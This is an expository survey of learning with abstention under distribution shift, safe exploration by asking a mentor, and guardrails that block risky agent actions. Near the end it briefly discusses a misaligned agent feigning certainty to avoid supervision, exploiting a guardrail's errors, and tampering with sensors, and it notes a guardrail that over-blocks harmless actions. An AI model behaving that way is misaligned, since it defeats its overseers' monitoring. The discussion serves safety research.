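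If an abstention costs 1 and an error costs 20, the worst cases are:

| Decision | Abstentions | Most errors possible | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the test set | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Reject the test set | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Abstain wherever surviving hypotheses disagree | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Abstain on type T only | 100 | 1 | 120 |

If type T is benign, calling every scan benign would have cost at most 20. We can't tell from the unlabelled scans whether type T is benign.

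A more lenient TDS learner wouldn't help. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier efficient TDS learners could reject a test set over a shift much smaller than $\epsilon$. They construct learners that tolerate shifts of roughly $\epsilon$. The shift here is ten times that size, and no sound learner could accept this test set.

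### How Rejectron decides where to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, finds the last row of the table by itself. It works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the training data.
2. Among the hypotheses that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet set aside.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, abstain wherever the two disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

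Suppose $h$ labels every scan in the example benign. The first search finds the hypothesis that type T is malignant, which disagrees with $h$ on 10% of the test set, so Rejectron abstains on type T. No surviving hypothesis then disagrees with $h$ on more than one accepted scan, or 0.1% of the set, so the algorithm stops.

Rejectron limits errors because $f$ is itself a surviving hypothesis. When Rejectron stops, each surviving hypothesis, including $f$, disagrees with $h$ only on accepted inputs that make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test set. Rejectron limits abstentions on $P$ because it never abstains on a training input, and new inputs from $P$ resemble the training inputs. Each round sets aside more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

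With $n$ labelled training inputs, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a class of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the abstention rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$ and the error rate on $Q$ at most $2\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}}$$

apart from a small term for the failure probability. For $d$ = 10 and 100,000 inputs of each sort, $\epsilon^*$ is about 10%, which permits an error rate of 20% and is little use to a hospital. Bringing it down to 1.2% takes about 10 million of each. Without a shift, the error rate falls roughly as $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

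The square root comes from the number of rounds. Ignoring logarithms, each round can add up to about $d/n$ to the abstention rate on $P$, so $1/\epsilon$ rounds can add $d/(n\epsilon)$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means fewer errors but more abstentions, and the two bounds are equal at $\epsilon = \sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

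The guarantee requires the class to contain the true rule. If the best hypothesis in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and abstention rates both stay below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. For $\eta$ = 1%, that is 10%, up to a constant factor.

In return, the algorithm withstands a powerful adversary. Suppose a spammer has a copy of the finished classifier $h$, finds one image that it misclassifies, and sends that image thousands of times. A selector that doesn't use the test set can't guard against this, because the spammer can look for a misclassified image that the selector accepts. Rejectron chooses where to abstain after the images arrive, so it can detect them by their repetition. The theorem for this case holds even if the adversary knows the training data, $f$, $h$ and the algorithm, and can replace any of the test inputs.

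### A fixed price for abstaining

PQ learning sets separate limits on errors and abstentions, but a hospital that knows what each costs could minimise the total. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, do this with a fixed price $\alpha$ for each abstention, where an error costs 1. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) Their algorithm picks a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each test input $x_i$ so as to solve

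$$\min_{a}\; \max_{g \in V}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)\} \Big)$$

where $V$ is the set of surviving hypotheses. It asks how bad each pattern of abstentions could turn out to be if any surviving hypothesis were true, and picks the pattern with the best worst case. Every quantity in the formula is known, although neither $P$, $Q$ nor $f$ is. For the hospital's test set, with $\alpha$ = 1/20, the solution is to abstain on essentially all the scans of type T and on nothing else.

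The expected loss per test input is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d \log_2 3n}{n}$$

The first term is the loss from abstaining on the foreign inputs, and the second is the usual loss from learning from $n$ examples without a shift. With $d$ = 10, $n$ = 100,000, $\alpha$ = 1/20 and a test distribution that is 10% foreign, the bound is 0.5% + 0.36%. That is the same loss as about 173 abstentions per 1,000 scans, compared with 1,000 for rejecting them all. A hospital that knew which scans were foreign, and abstained on those, would get essentially the same guarantee.

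The second term has no square root, even though Goldwasser and colleagues proved that PQ learning can't avoid one. Kalai and Kanade trace the difference to inputs that are common in the test set but so rare under $P$ that the training labels don't settle them. A PQ learner that abstains on these inputs uses up the abstentions it is allowed on $P$, and one that predicts risks too many errors on $Q$. When each abstention on a test input instead adds a fixed loss of $\alpha$, the learner isn't penalized for abstentions on $P$. It can abstain on all of these test inputs, at a loss of $\alpha$ each, without working out which of them came from $P$.

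They also show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. Let $P$ be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and $Q$ uniform on the lower half. The total variation distance is large, at 0.5, and the bound above comes to 2.5% + 0.36%. But $Q$ is never more than twice as dense as $P$, so a classifier's error rate on $Q$ is at most double its rate on $P$. A refined bound that uses this fact gives 0.73%, with no allowance for abstaining.

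These bounds hold for the expected loss. The loss on a particular test set can exceed them, since the number of foreign inputs in it varies. The bounds also require the rejection cost to be known in advance and the same for every input, as in Chow's rule.

### Turning one kind of learner into the other

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner, computes the fraction of test inputs that its selector rejects, and accepts the test set if that fraction is below, say, $2\epsilon$. If $Q = P$, the selector rejects at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs on average, so a large enough test set is accepted. If the test set is accepted, using $h$ on every input gives an error rate of little more than $3\epsilon$, with at most $\epsilon$ from the inputs the selector accepts and about $2\epsilon$ from those it rejects.

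*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do the reverse and build a PQ learner from any TDS learner that works for every training distribution. This is surprising because a verdict on 1,000 scans together doesn't identify which scans led to it.

If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier already meets the PQ conditions, with a selector that never abstains. If it rejects, more work is needed. Suppose the learner takes 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they come from $P$, but only 49% of the time when they come from $Q$. Start with 1,000 inputs from $P$ and replace them one by one with inputs from $Q$. The acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.05 points or more. Keep suitable choices of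 the other 999 inputs fixed and put a new input in that position. The learner is slightly more likely to accept if the new input came from $P$ than if it came from $Q$, so its decision on the whole set can serve as a very weak test of that single input.

*Boosting* is the standard technique for combining many weak tests into a strong one. It repeatedly reweights the data towards the cases that earlier tests got wrong and finds a new test for the reweighted data. This can fail here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data. It then supplies a classifier and no new test, and the classifier is only guaranteed to be accurate on the reweighted inputs.

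Klivans and colleagues avoid this by dividing up the inputs instead. A weak test sends each input one way or the other, and the TDS learner then runs afresh on the training and test inputs that arrive at each place. The division continues until every region is of one of three kinds:

| Region | What the PQ learner does there | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Uses the classifier it supplies | Soundness limits the errors in the region |
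| Nearly all the inputs are test inputs | Abstains | Few inputs from $P$ fall there |
| Nearly all the inputs are training inputs | Makes any prediction | Few inputs from $Q$ fall there |

In the hospital's case, type T would fall in a region of the second kind. The error and abstention rates both stay within a constant factor of $\epsilon$.

The construction is efficient only in the sense that its running time is polynomial. The number of successive divisions can grow as $m^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $m$ is the number of inputs the TDS learner needs. For $m$ = 1,000 and $\epsilon$ = 1%, that is several million, up to a constant factor, and judging a new scan can mean running the TDS learner at each division. This is impractical for a medical system, but the theorem is useful for what it implies about how hard the two problems are.

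### Why both are hard in general

Rejectron needs a program that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, even when no hypothesis fits them all. In step 2, it runs this program on many copies of each training input, labelled by $h$, plus one copy of each test input, given the opposite label to $h$'s. For many simple classes of hypotheses, this minimisation is intractable in the worst case.

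A simpler approach is to train a second model to tell test inputs from training inputs, and abstain on inputs that clearly come from the test set. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give a small example where this fails. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, and each hypothesis cuts the circle in half with a line through the centre. The training points are at north and south, and the test set adds points at east and west. The training labels don't determine the labels of the new points, so the learner should abstain on them. But every such line (unless it passes through one of the points) leaves one old point and one new point on each side, so no hypothesis in the class can separate the new points from the old.

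Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first splits the inputs by the label $h$ gives them. If $h$ labels north and east positive, a line through the centre can now separate those two points, and the same works for south and west. The algorithm needs only a *reliable learner*, which finds a hypothesis that has almost no false positives and still identifies about as many positives as possible. They prove that a class has an efficient PQ learner exactly when it has efficient reliable learners for both kinds of error.

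That requirement is demanding even for conjunctions (rules that require several features at once), which are easy to learn when there is no shift. Several conjunctions can be joined with "or", so that a scan is malignant if it fits any one of $s$ patterns. No pattern flags a benign scan, and at least one catches at least $1/s$ of the malignant ones. A reliable learner for conjunctions could therefore find a rule that does about as well as that pattern, and boosting could combine many such rules into an accurate classifier. Researchers have looked for an efficient way to learn these "or" rules since 1984 without finding one.

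The equivalence shows that TDS learning does not escape this problem. That was still an open possibility before 2026, because one verdict on a whole test set seems easier to reach than a separate verdict on each point. Klivans and colleagues conclude that TDS learning of conjunctions is as hard as learning the "or" rules. For linear classifiers, it is at least as hard as learning regions bounded by many flat surfaces, and nobody has an efficient method even for two surfaces. These results are conditional. They show that an efficient TDS learner would solve problems that have resisted decades of effort, but they don't prove that no such learner exists.

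### Easier cases and tests for harmful shift

The hardness results apply to learners that must work for every training distribution. Efficient methods exist when the training inputs follow a known, regular distribution such as a Gaussian, and some of these methods test only for harmful shift, not for every shift.

One test in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* uses the disagreements between plausible classifiers. If the training data locate a linear boundary to within a small margin, the labels are certain everywhere except in a narrow band around it. The learner counts the test inputs in the band and accepts the test set if there are few. The test set can differ from the training data in any other way and still pass. The method works efficiently for boundaries through the centre of the distribution, but in general the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number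 of features.

A second test in the same paper compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features, such as means, variances and correlations. If the low-order moments of the test inputs match those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign to predict. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same in both sets, and a polynomial that fits well in one also fits well in the other. This test works for more classes, including decision trees, but it is the one that rejects whole test sets over tiny shifts.

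Goel and colleagues adapt a test of this kind to find the inputs that make a test set fail. If some polynomial has a much larger average square on the test set than it should, then nearly all the inputs where that square exceeds a suitable threshold are foreign. The algorithm removes every input above the threshold and checks again, until no polynomial's average square is much too large. With Gaussian training inputs, this gave the first PQ learners for linear classifiers whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

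Some classes remain hard even when the distribution is well behaved. For *monotone* functions, where adding a feature can never turn a positive label negative, ordinary learning of $d$ features takes time of about $2^{\sqrt{d}}$ with uniform training inputs, while TDS learning takes at least about $2^{d}$. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, ordinary learning of 100 features takes about a thousand steps, while TDS learning takes at least about $10^{30}$.

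The other way to avoid the hardness results is to let the learner ask for labels. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers that makes no assumption about either distribution. It can request the label of any input before it sees the test set. The learner requests labels for randomly chosen points, flips the sign of those with negative labels, and averages them all to estimate the direction of the boundary. It then predicts only for inputs far enough from the boundary that the remaining error in the estimate can't change the predicted label. It rescales the training inputs that are still unclassified so that some of them are also far from the boundary, and repeats the process until few are left.

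But the requested points are artificial, so a radiologist may have no answer for an image that no patient could produce, as with the user in the tank example who was asked to label random patterns.

### What the equivalence leaves open

The theorem compares how much computation two kinds of learner need, up to polynomial factors, when nothing is known about the training distribution. It doesn't show that their outputs are equally useful. On the hospital's test set, the TDS learner sends 1,000 scans to the radiologists, and the PQ learner sends 100. The theorem does rule out one possible defence of the all-or-nothing rule, that judging a whole test set is fundamentally easier than judging single points.

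Part of that defence may still hold when the training distribution is known. For linear classifiers with noisy labels and Gaussian inputs, Goel and colleagues obtain running times that grow roughly as $d^{1/\epsilon^4}$ for PQ learning and $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ for TDS learning. But these running times are for particular algorithms, and faster PQ learners may exist.

Some reasons for rejecting a model altogether are ethical rather than computational. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial programs that guess gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training faces were mostly light-skinned. A PQ learner could reduce the errors by abstaining far more often on dark-skinned people, but that would harm them in another way. The researchers advise collecting better data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

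Neither method protects against a change in the rule $f$. For example, if a new treatment leaves harmless marks that look like tumours, the correct label for the same scan can change while the unlabelled inputs look exactly as they did before.

PQ learning rejects single points, but its decision about one input can depend on the rest of the test set. With $\epsilon$ = 1%, Rejectron abstains on type T when 100 of the 1,000 scans are of that type, but if only five were, it would call all five benign. That makes sense for limiting the number of errors, but two patients with identical scans could be treated differently because of who else came to the hospital that month. The learner that asks for labels avoids this problem because it fixes its selector before it sees any test inputs.

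Methods for neural networks can use the test set similarly. *Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization* trains a network to fit the labelled data while lowering its confidence on the unlabelled test inputs, so that confidence should stay high only where the training data support it. On nine of ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, it detected the unfamiliar inputs better than the six other methods tested.

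All such methods have to collect the test inputs before judging them, which suits a hospital that reads its scans in batches. When each patient needs an answer immediately, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking afterwards, and note that a cluster of strange lung scans could have been valuable evidence of COVID-19 even in hindsight. But by then the program would already have given its predictions for those patients.

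## Asking for help or stopping where a mistake cannot be undone

Checking a decision afterwards helps only if someone can still correct it. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well later. Mistakes that can't be undone are a particular problem for an *agent*, a system that takes one action after another and learns from the results, because it may have to act before it has learned which actions are dangerous.

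Theorists usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the total reward of the best available *policy* (a rule that picks an action for each input) minus the agent's own total. Learning succeeds if the regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Most algorithms with this guarantee try every action and keep the ones that work, which is fine when the agent can recover from every mistake and each mistake loses a limited amount of reward. Over a million steps, a mistake that loses 100 units of reward adds only 0.0001 to the average regret.

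*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show how learning by trial and error can fail when a mistake cannot be undone. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If it tries one, it has an even chance of being stuck with low reward, and nothing it learns from the result can help it recover. Some theorists avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current position. By that standard, an agent stuck with low reward is performing perfectly, because every action available to it is equally bad.

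"Irreversible" can also have a milder meaning, that the agent cannot recover without outside help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that get stuck in this way, for instance by pushing an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states and requests help if the robot enters one, whereas in Heaven or Hell the agent has to ask before it acts.

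Under an all-or-nothing rule, this agent could only explore everything or do nothing. A check at each input lets it act where it already knows enough and ask a person or stop everywhere else.

### Asking when models of a person disagree

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by copying someone who already acts safely. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that can ask a human demonstrator to choose the next action. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and his co-authors wanted guarantees that hold without such restarts.

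The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model gives a probability for every action, so the demonstrator may behave randomly, and one surprising choice need not rule a model out. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. At every step it then does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current weight.
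2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose three models of a driver have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The lightest model drops out, because 10% is less than 0.15 times the total weight. The other two give these probabilities for the next action:

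| | Brake | Steer left | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with weight 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model with weight 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Imitator, acting alone | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator asks the driver the remaining 20% of the time. It never accelerates on its own, because under one plausible model the driver never would. If both models had given braking and steering 50% each, it would not have asked. It can therefore distinguish a person who chooses at random from one it has not yet learned to model, which an opaque predictor in Christiano's problem could not do.

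As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator acting alone is never more likely to take a given action than the demonstrator would be. When the steps where the demonstrator chooses are included, each action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. In the example, that factor is 1.2. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero.

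If the true model has prior weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with $|A|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely.

They tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant booking, an employee chooses four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or about half a million, possible models of the employee. A client whose bookings clearly don't fit these wishes leaves permanently. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee for help about 487 times per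 run on average, and no client ever left. Clients request a booking on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models still under consideration gave one booking probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. For the travel agency, with equal prior weights, the limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps. Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event by its probability under the demonstrator. But even with two actions, a prior weight of 1/2 for the true model, $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this bound is below 100% only for events with a probability under the demonstrator of less than about $10^{-2100}$.

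All of this requires the true model to be on the list, the same condition that limited KWIK learning. Cohen and colleagues say meeting this condition is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think a good enough approximation would plausibly keep bad events rare too, but they don't prove it. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight, and they have no general advice for getting one.

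### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure how far the current input is from earlier ones instead of using Bayesian calculations, which are often intractable. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do. It never observes how dangerous its actions are, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

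Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ at input $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The assumption is that doing what the mentor did at a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do here. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray the way the mentor treated a 3 mm one adds at most one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The assumption fails if the danger jumps as soon as a spot exceeds 3 mm, unless the distance measure treats those two spots as very different.

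Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own right choice between two actions. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe in the middle, which averages 1 in 40,000 across the section. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses on the other 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero fails on the same construction.

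The agent also has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to be learnable if mistakes were harmless. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs can't be too concentrated. For arbitrary inputs, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best possible learner to make.

The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives every candidate policy a weight, picks one policy at random according to the weights, and proposes its action. At random moments the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. Before taking a proposed action, the agent also looks for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor chose that action. If that input is further from the current one than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor.

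Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each can be. In the version from the 2025 follow-up, with $T$ steps and $n$ features, the number of mistakes grows roughly as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ and the threshold shrinks as $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. Their product gives the *total* extra danger over all $T$ steps, which shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. Over a long enough run, the agent is almost as safe as its mentor and asks for help on very few of the steps.

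Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The exponent comes from having to cover the input space with questions, so the approach has the same trouble as nearest-neighbour methods for prediction sets when inputs have many features.

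An agent can avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing, so safety alone doesn't make it useful. The follow-up extends the result to reward, in environments where some states can never be left and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total reward, so an agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. The agent can fall behind by ending up in worse states than the mentor, or by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. To limit the loss from worse states, the proof treats any departure from the mentor's course as the catastrophe to avoid. If the total extra danger is at most $\delta$ and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, worse states reduce the total reward by at most $\delta T$ and worse actions by at most $\delta$. Since $\delta$ goes to zero,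 the average regret does too.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can obtain high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes and unbounded environment without resets. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be reckless too. If the policy class doesn't include the mentor's policy, the distance check still limits the danger of each mistake, but mistakes may continue indefinitely and their total danger need not vanish.

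They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides the computation it requires, it needs perfect distances, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and other collaborators tested such detectors on agents trained in CoinRun, a video game where the coin always lay against the right-hand wall during training, so the agent could not tell whether its goal was the coin or the wall. A simple rule to ask for help after failing to finish a level for a while recognised this kind of shift better than sophisticated detectors did, but it cannot help if the first wrong move is fatal.

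### Stopping when nobody can help

A mentor may be unable to help because they are asleep or responsible for thousands of agents. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with abstention. At each input, the agent either commits to an existing policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent observes the result only if it commits. The policy works at one familiar input, the origin, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

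Trying the policy even once can be disastrous. Suppose the reward for committing is $1 - L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the input's distance from the origin, and inputs come from a distribution for which the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits on its first step then has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every action once.

But caution can't always succeed either. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ steps lies at distance $T$. Committing might earn 1 at every step, or it might lose $LT-1$ at every step. The agent can only find out by committing, and a single commitment could lose as much as the agent would miss by never committing during the run. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that approaches zero in this case.

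Their algorithm confines trial and error to a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin:

1. Divide the region into small cubes, within which the reward can't vary much.
2. Outside the region, always abstain.
3. Inside it, commit, and record the average reward in each cube.
4. Once even an optimistic estimate of a cube's average is negative, abstain there permanently.

With $L$ = 1 and a million steps, the radius is about 14, so one commitment can lose about 14 times the largest possible gain. The algorithm commits on inputs inside the region until it has enough evidence against doing so, so it may make the same kind of mistake several times before it stops, but it limits how large those mistakes can be.

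For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret goes to zero, but can do so very slowly. If the share of inputs beyond distance $r$ is $1/r$, the agent abstains without learning on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million steps, and on 3.6% in a run of $10^{12}$. The bound also has a term for learning inside the region, which grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}$. Always abstaining has a regret of at most $T$, and with a single feature and all constants set to 1, the learning term doesn't fall below $T$ until about 25 million steps.

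Liaw and Plaut list further limits. The agent must know $L$ and the amount of noise, and the inputs must come independently from one distribution. Errors also count as irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss that ruins a run of 1,000 steps hardly affects the average over a billion. The guarantee therefore allows larger single losses in longer runs, even though a fatal crash is no more acceptable on a longer drive.

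### A limit on the risk of each action

The check can also be separate from the agent and block its actions one at a time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a guardrail. It considers competing theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. One theory is assumed to be correct, but which one is unknown. A majority vote among the theories can miss a danger that only the correct one predicts, but the highest estimate of harm is never below the correct theory's estimate.

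Some theories are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail consults only a *credible set*, which it selects by the same rule as the imitator's list of kept models. If the true theory has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm under the true theory}) \le \max_{\text{credible theories}} P(\text{harm})$$

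The bound holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues consider the inverse of the true theory's weight, which on average does not rise as data arrive. The chance that this inverse ever rises by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta w$, which is enough to keep it in the credible set. This holds even when the data depend on the agent's own actions, as they usually do for an agent that learns.

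The most pessimistic theory can imply a much higher risk than the average. Suppose theories with 99% of the weight imply that an action has a 0.1% risk, and one with the remaining 1% implies a 60% risk. The weighted average is 0.7%, which is below a limit of 5%. The maximum is 60%, so the guardrail blocks the action if the pessimistic theory is credible.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on an "exploding bandit", a simulated machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten yes/no values determines each arm's average reward, and each of the 1,024 possible lists is a separate theory. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm.

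With $\alpha$ near 1, the credible set contains little more than the leading theory, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point, but when the risk limit was 10% per action, going further made explosions come so early that the reward fell. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward, and sometimes the reverse. A guardrail given the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the risk limit was low, but not at 10% per action, because the risk adds up over 25 steps.

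An intermediate $\alpha$ may be a sensible compromise, but the theorem doesn't support it. Each theory starts with a weight of about 1/1,024, so 90% confidence in the bound requires an $\alpha$ below about 1/10,000, and above 1/1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, the maximum exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, even at large $\alpha$. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually made the estimate too low. The reassuring overall figure came from less dangerous actions, much as a prediction set can be right on average and wrong for one group of patients.

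The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is caution that blocks nearly every action. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The imitation and mentor algorithms request help when they are uncertain, and the answer reduces the uncertainty. But a blocked action produces no data, so a theory that is wrong only about blocked actions can keep them blocked forever. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

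Pessimism has one advantage that more data can't supply. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, the two fit the data equally well, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both are likely to stay in the credible set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, whereas a guardrail that followed only the leading theory might not.

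As with imitation, the bound requires a true theory with a positive prior weight. Finding the credible set is also harder than estimating the weights, and Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks for both. They ask how to correct for the networks' errors, especially if an agent learns to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

### Telling a language model it may quit

Agents built on language models have a much simpler fallback, which is to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested agents that use external tools to carry out a user's instructions. At each turn the agent writes down its reasoning, chooses a tool and reads the result, until it gives a final answer. By default, the agents tended to act even when there was danger. The researchers then added a prompt telling the agent that it could quit, and that it should if it couldn't rule out negative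 consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

Quitting at random would probably have reduced helpfulness more. Quitting can raise a task's safety score by at most 3 points, so the agents would have had to quit at least 13% of tasks to gain 0.4 on average. If they had picked those tasks at random and scored zero for helpfulness on each, a drop of only 0.03 in average helpfulness would mean that they had hardly been helpful to begin with. Either the agents chose fairly well when to quit, or quitting a risky task earned some points for helpfulness. The gain of 0.4 is an average, so it doesn't limit the chance of a disastrous action on any single task.

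This method relies on the agent's own judgment, so an agent whose goals differ from its designers' might claim to be certain in order to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts that such a misaligned agent would probably do this and not ask for help. He intends the method to be part of training, which may continue during deployment, rather than a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. The aim is to produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask for help.

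The reply makes sense as a plan for building agents, but it gives no protection if the training fails. In the imitation and mentor algorithms, a fixed calculation determines when the agent asks for help, so the agent has no separate report to falsify. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail goes further and evaluates the proposed action without relying on how sure the agent says it is, but an agent that found errors in the guardrail's estimates could exploit them without lying.

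## How well models' uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones

A system that hands doubtful cases to a person needs a score that separates its likely errors from its likely correct answers. The algorithms with guarantees compute that score from an explicit list of hypotheses. A large neural network has no such list, so engineers use rougher signals, mainly the probability the network assigns to its answer, disagreement among several models or samples, distance from the training data, and the confidence a model states when asked.

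### Where the scores come from

A neural network that classifies images computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible label, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the most common signal of the model's confidence, and it requires no extra computation. A similar signal is the gap between the two largest logits.

Language models assign a probability to each possible *token*, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter the model picks measures its certainty. Longer answers are harder to score because more probable text isn't necessarily more accurate. *When are likely answers right?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that methods that search for the most probable text often find text that is more probable but correct less often.

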